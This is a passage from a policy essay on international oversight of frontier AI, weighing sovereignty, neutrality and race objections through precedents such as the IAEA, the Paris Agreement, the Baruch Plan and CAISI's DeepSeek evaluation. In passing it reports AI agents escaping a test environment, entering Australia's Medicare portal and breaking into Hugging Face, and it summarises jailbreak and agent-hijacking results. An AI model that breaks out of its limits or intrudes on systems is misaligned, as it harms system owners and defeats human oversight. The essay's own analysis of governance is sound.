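Doubt about the danger itself lies behind much of this objection. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, links the administration's stance to its scepticism about large-scale risks. Kratsios spoke of "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council. A year later Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, as Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported. The argument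 about authority does not depend on this doubt, but the doubt makes it much more persuasive, because a government has little reason to give up authority to reduce a small danger.

Russia shares the United States' concern about who has authority over AI. In the 2025 debate, Russia's representative said he could not see how AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate. But he supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole, as long as it respected state sovereignty and developers complied with national laws. Russia therefore accepts a UN role that the United States rejects, though both want national law to govern developers.

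### Which kind of sovereignty a referee would reduce

In *Sovereignty* (1999), Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University, distinguished four meanings of the term. The table applies them to an oversight body that only publishes its findings and to one that can keep a model off the market.

| Krasner's term | What it means | A referee that only publishes findings | A referee that can block a model |
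|---|---|---|---|
| International legal sovereignty | Other states recognise the state as an independent equal that can make treaties | No effect | No effect, if the state joined by treaty |
| Westphalian sovereignty | Outsiders have no authority over decisions inside the state | Little or no effect | Reduces it |
| Domestic sovereignty | The government has effective control within its borders | May increase it, since the government learns more about its own companies | Mixed: companies face more control, but the government shares it |
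| Interdependence sovereignty | The government can control what crosses its borders | May increase it for countries that use foreign AI | May increase it further |

The American speeches are about Westphalian sovereignty, since "control" and "self-determination" both concern who decides. An international body that could forbid an American company to release a model would clearly reduce this kind of sovereignty. Krasner adds that a government can also compromise it by invitation, when it voluntarily gives outsiders a say. So even though a treaty makes the arrangement lawful, the government still has less authority over its own affairs.

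A referee can publish a finding without exercising authority over any government. If it reported that a model helps people attack power grids, the American government could ignore the report, dispute it or act on it. Customers might still leave, and other governments might ban the model from their own markets. But they would be making their own decisions, and sovereignty does not give a country the right to have others ignore evidence.

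The strength of the objection also depends on how the outside body gets its evidence. If the body could itself order a company in the United States to hand over training records or open a data centre, it would be exercising authority there, even if it only wrote a report afterwards. If Congress required companies by law to cooperate, the order would come from the American government. The objection therefore applies strongly to an inspectorate with its own powers of entry, weakly to tests required by national law, and hardly at all to joint testing by consent.

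On this analysis, the UN's scientific panel, which the United States also opposed, does not reduce Westphalian sovereignty, because it makes no decisions. If the panel is "purely symbolic", as Kratsios might call it, it cannot also be a sacrifice of self-determination. A government that objects to it on grounds of sovereignty has to argue that it will become more powerful.

An inspection body's findings can lead to orders if another body has the power to act on them. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions before the end of the year. The IAEA's inspectors had only gathered evidence. The United States and China could veto sanctions against themselves, so governments without a veto have more reason to worry about what an inspection body's findings might lead to.

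### The Wimbledon judgment and the best reply to it

A court case bears directly on whether a state gives up its sovereignty when it accepts outside rules. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, claiming that it had to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all countries at peace with Germany. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

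Germany argued that neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty, so the treaty could not have taken it away. In August 1923 nine of the twelve judges disagreed. They accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but denied that making one means giving up sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

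This answers the claim that oversight by treaty is incompatible with sovereignty, but it does not show that any particular treaty is wise. The case is also an imperfect example of free consent, since Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under the threat of renewed war. An American government would face no such threat and could refuse to sign. If it did sign a treaty, the president would need the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

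A defender of the American position can grant all this and still object on two grounds. First, consent today binds later governments. Voters could elect a president who had promised to leave AI alone and find that a predecessor had already accepted limits on it. Second, an international body's powers can grow after states join, leaving a government's successors subject to powers it never agreed to.

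The IAEA's history gives some support to the worry about growing powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites. In 1995 the agency's board went along with new measures that the agency believed its existing agreements already allowed, such as testing swabs from inspected sites for tiny traces of nuclear material. Governments did not have to ratify anything new. The board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors broader access, but it applies only to states that accept it.

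The pressure to expand an outside body's powers would probably be greater for AI. A limit on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less, and last year's tests may miss what this year's models can do. The body would soon be useless if it could not update its rules, but if it could update them freely, it would be exercising powers that no legislature had approved.

Treaties can reduce both problems by letting members leave, requiring each state to accept any new power separately, or expiring unless members renew them. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Leaving is a realistic option for a powerful country. Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels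 with climate change in UN address*).

But these protections have drawbacks. If a country can leave on three months' notice, its rivals cannot rely on the checks for much longer than that. Expiry dates may also be removed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A government that wants to avoid binding its successors therefore has to accept that it and other countries will find each other's commitments less reassuring.

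### Nuclear inspections exempt the strongest states

Supporters of an international institution for AI often point to the IAEA, as Norway's prime minister did when he launched the Call. Its inspections show that sovereign states will let foreign officials into sensitive industrial sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, each member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to conclude an agreement that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so it does not bind them.

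The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Unlike the other members, they did not have to accept inspections.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all voluntarily accepted some inspections. President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in 1967 to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities, excluding those with direct significance for national security, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The IAEA inspects only a few sites in the five countries because it prefers to spend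 its limited budget where inspections can detect a new weapons programme.

This precedent helps both sides. It supports the view that a country can consent to inspection and remain sovereign, and it shows that the United States has accepted international inspectors in some of its own plants. But it also suggests that the strongest states will agree to a system that mostly checks others. A similar system for AI would exempt the countries with the most advanced developers, above all the United States and China, and inspect countries that have no frontier models.

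The reason for the nuclear exemption does not apply to AI. Inspectors check that a country is not diverting material from power plants to bombs, which would make little sense in a country that is allowed to have bombs. With frontier AI, much of the concern is about the systems that the leading companies already have. This includes accidents, such as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, which could happen in any country that trains such models. Exempting the countries where the leading companies are based would therefore leave out much of what oversight is meant to cover.

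Great powers sometimes accept inspections on equal terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives no member special privileges, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. However, it bans chemical weapons for everyone. Nobody expects the United States or China to give up frontier AI, so a treaty on AI would have to regulate something that its most powerful members intend to keep building.

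### Climate reviews leave decisions to governments

In the climate talks, China raised the objection about sovereignty. At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the American government wanted international verification of large developing countries' actions on emissions. China was willing to report its own figures but resisted outside verification of measures it paid for itself. The dispute nearly caused the negotiations to fail.

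The compromise in the Copenhagen Accord replaced verification with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would respect national sovereignty. A year later, in Cancún, governments added that the process would be non-intrusive and non-punitive. Article 13 of the 2015 Paris Agreement extended similar language to every country, calling for a transparency framework that is "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respects national sovereignty.

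Under these rules, a government reports its emissions and its progress towards a target it chose itself. A team of experts from other countries then checks whether the report follows the agreed methods, asks questions and publishes its review. The team may suggest improvements to the reporting but may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough. A country that misses its target faces no penalty.

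China resisted outside verification at the Copenhagen climate talks but accepted outside review six years later, once the rules made clear that reviewers could not give orders. This suggests that China had been concerned partly about the possible consequences of a review, and not only about the scrutiny itself.

A similar arrangement for AI would let reviewers say whether a company had run its safety tests as described, without saying whether it should release the model. That would be useful because companies sometimes withhold details of their tests. But AI reports would be harder to check than climate reports. Scientists can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellite measurements, which makes a badly false report risky. They have no comparable way to tell from outside what an unreleased model can do, so a non-intrusive review of AI would depend much more on the honesty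 of the company or state under review.

The American withdrawals also show that careful wording can't always keep a country in an agreement. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement protects sovereignty about as well as a review system can, and Trump left anyway. According to Kovac, he regards climate change as a hoax, so stronger protection for sovereignty was unlikely to keep him in. He has compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which suggests that he could also reject a similarly gentle review system for AI.

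### The opposite argument: without evidence, states depend on foreign companies

Many governments cite sovereignty as a reason for international oversight. In the 2025 Security Council debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" and Yemen's representative called AI an issue of sovereignty and dignity. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that a few countries and companies controlled most AI development and regulation, and that only a global framework could limit their power over everyone else. Panama's foreign minister asked the Council to promote independent auditing of AI systems.

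Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the same point to the General Assembly in September 2026. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported that he described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a small number of companies and individuals. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), one of his requests was for the countries that lead in AI to share information about emerging safety risks. This modest request would leave every decision with national governments.

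One reply to this objection starts from Kratsios's own premise that governance should serve the people it affects. He said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Those more than 750 million people depend on systems that American companies test and American authorities oversee, but they can't vote in American elections. If people should have a say in the rules they live with, purely American oversight fails them just as a purely international body would fail Americans.

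Kratsios would answer that each country remains free to regulate AI within its own borders, and he urged governments to adopt their own "sovereign policies". But to regulate a foreign system, a government needs to know what the system will do once it arrives. Without that knowledge, the ability to control what crosses its border, which Krasner calls interdependence sovereignty, is of little use.

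In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that can carry out computer tasks by itself, entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia has full legal authority over Medicare and can examine the portal's records. But OpenAI, the American company that ran the agent, would normally hold the best evidence of why the agent entered the portal, such as its instructions, its working text and the results of earlier tests. Without an independent source, Australia has to ask OpenAI what happened and decide whether to believe the answer.

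An independent referee could help before and after such an incident. Tests before release might show that a model tends to enter systems without permission, and Australian officials could then strengthen their defences. After an intrusion, a referee with access to the company's records could check the company's explanation. The referee could not guarantee that tests would catch the problem, and Australia could not inspect OpenAI's offices on its own authority. But a referee would give the Australian government more control over its own systems.

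Relying on a company can also mean relying on its home government. In June, for example, the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. That month the European Union proposed rules meant to stop suppliers from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public computing services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes a common view that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have real sovereignty over AI, and that every other state depends on one or both.

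The American government offers these countries a different remedy. Kratsios promised infrastructure that the buying country owns, data that stays within its borders, and open-source models that it can adapt. This would reduce some kinds of dependence. A country that has a model's weights can keep using the model if the supplier leaves, and with enough expertise it can run its own tests. But the most advanced American models mostly come without weights, and no such arrangement covers an agent that enters a government portal uninvited.

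An outside oversight body would not end a state's dependence on a model either, since the state could learn that the model was unsafe and still have no good alternative. The state would also have to rely on the oversight body, though it might at least have a vote in how that body worked.

Australia would benefit from outside evidence, but that does not oblige the United States to provide it. The American government would need its own reason, and selling AI abroad might give it one. Kratsios himself named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, and foreign buyers have even less reason to take an American company's word. Some countries already offer outside checks as part of a bargain. The United Arab Emirates, which wants advanced American chips, proposed a system that would let its Pax Silica partners verify where such chips are, who controls them and whether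 their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

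## The objection that the referee would not be neutral

A government can accept that treaties are compatible with sovereignty and still refuse a particular referee because it expects that referee to favour someone else. The United States and China each object that the referee would favour the other, and they can do so without claiming that the referee would cheat.

### How an honest referee can favour one side

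Whoever appoints a referee's staff affects its findings, even if the staff are honest. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that judges on the UN's main court voted for their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party. The judges may have found their own country's view of the law more convincing. But nationality does not decide every vote. In the *Wimbledon* case, the Italian judge joined the German judge in siding with Germany, although Italy was one of the countries suing.

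Funding is a cruder form of influence, because a state can withhold its contributions. The United States and China are together responsible for about 42% of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027. If a testing body were funded the same way, offending either country could cost it a fifth of its income.

The choice of tests can favour a country even when every result is correct. Suppose one country's models resist hackers well but repeat government propaganda, while another country's models do the reverse. A referee could reasonably focus on either hacking or propaganda, and that choice would decide which country's models ranked higher.

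The language a referee tests in can also bias its findings. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard list of harmful requests. In English, it complied with fewer than 1% of them. When the researchers translated the requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages with little training data, it complied with 79% in at least one of those languages. A referee that tested only in English would honestly have reported that GPT-4 was safe, and Zulu speakers would have had good reason to distrust the report.

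A referee can also report only on the models it has access to. METR has published problems with American models because American companies gave it access. A company that refuses access avoids such criticism, so the most cooperative companies can end up with the worst records. Publishing a model's weights can similarly expose a company to more criticism, because anyone can download the model, attack it and publish the results, whereas testers of a closed model often need the company's permission.

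### What China has asked for

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is an early and fairly full statement of the Chinese position. It supports a testing system based on levels of risk and says developers should build AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but it does not specify who would do the reviewing. It also supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. But it opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development.

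Two years later, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) again called for a system of risk testing and named the UN as the main channel for governance. It backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and gave a role to the established international standards bodies. The plan also encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" to help developing countries. Mutual recognition usually means that each side accepts the other's test results, so Chinese testers could go on testing Chinese models without outsiders present.

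China has since founded an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, its functions include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning technical standards and promoting convergence with the UN's work. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and none of its functions is testing or inspection, so it is not yet a rival referee.

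WAICO is also somewhat at odds with China's insistence on the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

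The day after the signing, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, said this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. China therefore seems to take the danger more seriously than the Trump administration, so its reluctance about outside referees probably has another cause.

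The foreign ministry's statements that September fit this pattern. After several American executives called for slower development, and Amodei of Anthropic warned about a Chinese lead, a spokesman complained of "fear-mongering" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). A day later he said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, repeated that the UN should be the main channel, and pointed to a new version of China's own AI Safety Governance Framework (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

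China has asked for testing since 2023, so it does not oppose measurement as such. It objects to groups that exclude it or that exist to hold it back. But its support for the UN does not amount to accepting UN inspectors, and China does not offer an outside body access to a Chinese developer's unreleased models, training records or data centres in any of these documents. When China discusses oversight of its own developers, it talks about Chinese law. The government already requires companies to file a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release, according to DigiChina.

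China's reaction to the Call is hard to interpret for the same reason. In early July 2026 its foreign minister visited Finland, Norway, Denmark and Sweden. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026), the two sides agreed to talk more about governing AI and to explore common rules. Finland and Norway launched the Call eleven weeks later without China. The Call proposes that UN members explore the new institution, which is close to what China asked for in 2023. But it also demands mandatory outside testing, which China has never accepted for its own companies.

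### Russia, India and African states

In July 2025, the BRICS group issued a joint statement on governing AI. BRICS brings together large economies outside the Western alliances, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, respect for national laws, and a real say for developing countries, but they did not ask for inspections.

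Russia then signed the WAICO agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Russia's signatory as Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin. The signing fits Russia's earlier acceptance of a coordinating role for the UN alongside national control of developers. Russia has more reason to fear a body run by the West than one run from Shanghai, but it has not offered to let either inspect its developers.

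India has kept more distance from China. Magliveras lists Brazil, Russia and South Africa among WAICO's founders but not India, though his list is incomplete. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global standards that would build trust, data sets free from bias, and governance that secured access for all, especially in the Global South. It would be natural for India to ask the same of a referee. A body that tested models mainly in English and Mandarin would be of limited use to a country with 22 officially recognised languages.

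Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Call in September. So did Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. Ethiopia and Cameroon were also among WAICO's founders, and Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These governments have less to fear from a hostile referee than from one that ignores them. In its 2024 AI strategy, the African Union asks for data in African languages and a stronger African voice in global rules. Two researchers at Stellenbosch University, writing in South Africa's Daily Maverick, observed that African governments do not control the weights, updates or audit mechanisms of the systems their countries use.

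Joining several bodies is a sensible answer to this problem. A country with no frontier developer has little to fear from an inspector, and it can compare rival evaluators' findings. But this works only as long as the rival sides allow it to be a member of both.

### The American fear of a body that rivals could steer

Like China, the American government has doubts about neutrality. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It complained that some of these bodies' work on AI had promoted heavy regulation or cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

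A year later the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities, warning that they could not belong to the American-led group and also join "duplicative initiatives" that made conflicting demands. The draft did not name China, and it is unclear whether the department sent it. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, which carried Reuters' report of the draft, attributed the alarm to Kazakhstan's double membership. China's foreign ministry answered that countries could choose their own partners and AI models, and that it opposed "bloc confrontation", according to News' *China says nations free to choose AI models* (2026).

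WAICO's founding agreement gives the Americans some grounds for suspicion. China proposed the organisation and hosts it. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of the members, so if all 29 founders joined, 20 could hold a meeting and 14 could carry a vote. (Magliveras says 13, apparently by rounding down.) The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so China and two partners could write the early rules. The council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

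At the UN, American officials have a simpler worry, which is that they will be outvoted. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and the United States lost the vote on the scientific panel heavily. American officials can reasonably expect to lose similar votes in future, including on who should run a testing body. The loss doesn't prove that the panel is biased, since its members come from many countries and the majority may have been right.

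### CAISI tests a Chinese model

Both governments have some experience of being measured by a rival. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his Action Plan, President Trump had instructed CAISI to study Chinese models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without the company's help or permission.

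According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The table gives the main results.

| What CAISI measured | Result |
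|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Agent hijacking, where hidden instructions divert a model from its user's task | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey |
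| Jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

The jailbreaking result is hard to dismiss as propaganda. DeepSeek's own researchers had written in *Nature* about two weeks earlier that jailbreaks could get their R1 model to produce dangerous content, including plans for making explosives. Since the weights are public, a Chinese laboratory could run the same kind of attack and publish any different figure it found.

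Other results depend more on what CAISI chose to compare. The claim about cost is based on a comparison with one American model. The phrase "12 times more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%, which would call for very different precautions. CAISI counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but its summary mentions no matching test for American narratives. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private.

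The presentation of the results did the most damage to CAISI's neutrality. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, introduced them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". The phrase "adversary AI" soon appeared near the top of the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. Eric Hartford, an American developer who adapts open models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models but had treated ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national security threat.

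China does not seem to have answered CAISI's figures in any detail. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, China's foreign ministry said they were overstretching the idea of national security, a complaint Xi later repeated in Shanghai. That reply addresses the motive for the tests but not their results. The evaluation suggests that a rival's measurements can be mostly right and still fail to persuade the other side. CAISI's evaluation would have been more convincing if it had published all its tests and left Lutnick's comments out of the announcement.

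### China questions an American chip

The roles were reversed two months earlier. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply evidence. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the American government had just agreed to let it resume sales there.

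Its suspicion had some basis. In May Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location, to make it harder for smugglers to divert them to China. The Chinese regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check does not require reading the user's data or giving anyone the power to switch the chip off.

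A Chinese buyer, however, can't easily confirm that the chip's hidden software does only this. The buyer would have to trust Nvidia or the American government, which the Chinese authorities did not want to do. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued publicly that no chip should have a kill switch or a built-in backdoor. He was answering lawmakers in Washington as much as the regulator in Beijing.

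The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence when it summoned the American company. China also wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. An independent laboratory with access to the chip's design and software could have helped settle the matter. The company denied the charge, the regulator kept its doubts, and neither had much reason to believe the other.

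### Why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan

In September 2026, Guterres urged the United States and China to follow the example of Cold War rivals who had learned to manage shared dangers, Gulf News reported. But the first attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a referee for a dangerous technology failed, largely because the Soviet Union expected the referee to be on the American side.

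On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about making them. This was a substantial offer, because no other country had the bomb.

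Baruch also required that any state breaking the rules face penalties, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to escape them. He thought the system would otherwise be useless against the countries that mattered most.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a counterproposal that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to give up the veto. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the control body's majority.

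He was right about the majority. The commission had twelve members in 1946, and only Poland was a reliable Soviet ally. On 30 December, ten members voted for a report based on the American Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Under the plan, similar majorities could have decided what nuclear industry the Soviet Union might have and whether it deserved punishment. The timing was also unequal, because the United States would have kept its bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines.

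The Soviet alternative, a ban without controls, was much weaker because no country could have known whether the others had complied. Stalin was already building a bomb, which his scientists tested in August 1949, so he might well have rejected even a neutral authority. Gromyko's objection was a sound argument against letting a hostile majority run Soviet industry and punish the Soviet state, but it did not show that a mixed team of inspectors could not report its findings accurately. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came close to conceding this in December 1946, when he said that the veto would not apply to the everyday work of control commissions.

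For AI, this suggests separating the people who establish facts from any body that votes on consequences, because a state that expects to lose the vote has less to fear from the fact-finders. A country's view of neutrality can also change depending on whether it expects to win. In 1946 the United States was happy to drop the veto because it expected to win votes. Today it expects to lose votes in the UN and objects to the UN's role, while China, which expects support from developing countries, calls the UN the main channel.

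### What happens when one government controls access

A referee could have balanced staff and fair tests and still depend on one government for access to the model. The American directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, raised this problem for anyone who wants to test American models from abroad.

A directive that restricts access by nationality treats a foreign safety researcher the same as a foreign hacker. Unless it includes an exception, an evaluator in London or Singapore loses access on the same day as everyone else, perhaps halfway through a test. The evaluator can no longer repeat earlier experiments or find out why an agent based on the model misbehaved the week before. An American testing body that employs foreign nationals might have to take them off the work.

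The possibility of such an order may affect evaluators who never face one. A foreign institute that depends on American permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing American officials, even if nobody has threatened it. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed a few days later would not remove this reason. If the American government chose the partners, it would still control which foreigners may test American models.

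Chinese evaluators already had poor access to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese ones. A Chinese institute that wanted to answer CAISI's report with a comparable study could test American models with open weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but would have no authorised way to test the best ones. CAISI, by contrast, could test any model DeepSeek published.

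That advantage may not last. Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, according to The Indian Express. Beijing could have good security reasons, as the Americans may have had in June. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in a model has to be able to restrict access quickly. But evaluators are among the people who could tell other countries whether the flaw was real, so an order that cuts off their access is also harder to check.

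### Mixed panels, rival test-setters and published methods

A mixed panel is the most obvious way to deal with biased appointments. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three, or an outside authority does if they can't agree. The tribunal has settled almost 4,000 cases between two hostile states. It continued to operate even after two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague in 1984.

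A similar panel for AI might have three Americans, three Chinese and three others. If the Americans and Chinese split along national lines, the other three would decide, so the two governments would fight over who those three were. This would still be better than letting one side decide everything. But a mixed membership will not satisfy a government that objects to the institution itself. The UN's scientific panel draws its members from every region, and the United States still voted against appointing them.

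If the right to set tests rotates, with American experts designing them one year and Chinese experts the next, the biases may cancel out over a decade, but a model released this year faces only one group's biases. It would be better for both groups to design tests for the same models at the same time and report the results separately.

Suppose an American model resists attacks better than a Chinese one. If American testers exaggerated the gap and Chinese testers understated it, the true gap would lie between their figures. CAISI's jailbreaking test gave a gap of 86 percentage points. If a Chinese team's test gave 60, the two governments could disagree about the size of the problem but hardly about whether it existed. If it put the Chinese model 10 points ahead, everyone would learn that the result depended on who wrote the test.

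This works only if each team errs in its own country's favour. Both teams could also miss the same risk, most likely one that matters to neither. For example, an American and a Chinese team might agree that a model is safe in English and Mandarin but miss that it is dangerous in Swahili. As a remedy, Komaitis (2026) proposes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that countries build their own testing centres and connect them through common standards, so that results from London and Nairobi can be compared. He points out that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. But many countries lack the money and skilled people such a network needs, and two centres can follow the same standard and still prioritise different risks.

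If a referee published its methods, critics could check the choices it made. But if it also published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and then a good score would mean little. The referee could instead publish its method in advance with a digital fingerprint of the secret questions, and release the questions once it stops using them. After the release, anyone could confirm that the referee had not swapped in harder questions for a company it disliked, and judge whether the questions had been fair.

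None of these methods helps an evaluator who cannot get access to the model. Komaitis says his network would need accreditation and controlled access to models, but only the governments that host the developers can guarantee that access. The United States and China could each agree in advance to exempt accredited evaluators from emergency restrictions on a model, or to let them finish their tests in a secure facility in the host country. The host could still break its promise, but other governments would then know that a referee they had accepted in advance had lost access.

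## The objection that checks would help a rival

Even neutral oversight could do harm if only one country complied. Waiting for test results and answering inspectors' questions takes a developer time and staff, while a competitor abroad may refuse the checks, or accept them and cheat. The country that complied would then lose part of its lead, and if AI is as powerful as its makers claim, it might never regain it.

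The same rules could also constrain one country more than another. Employees of American AI companies talk to journalists, and courts can make the companies hand over documents. A training run would probably be harder to hide in California than in a Chinese state laboratory, so an American government could reasonably expect to be the only one keeping its promise.

### The race argument in Washington and Beijing

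The Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Two months earlier, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat had asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI if it got out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer allows for an agreement to pause if someone could show that China had paused as well.

US officials have sounded less open to checks on AI in 2026. In September, Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government must protect the country if AI causes harm, but that "we cannot afford to not be at the leading edge". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Trump repeated his slogan on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen.

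On the same day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The second is more plausible, since a defender with the better model may find the security flaws in its own software first. But that is a reason to give defenders early access to a model, which a government can do while testers are still examining it.

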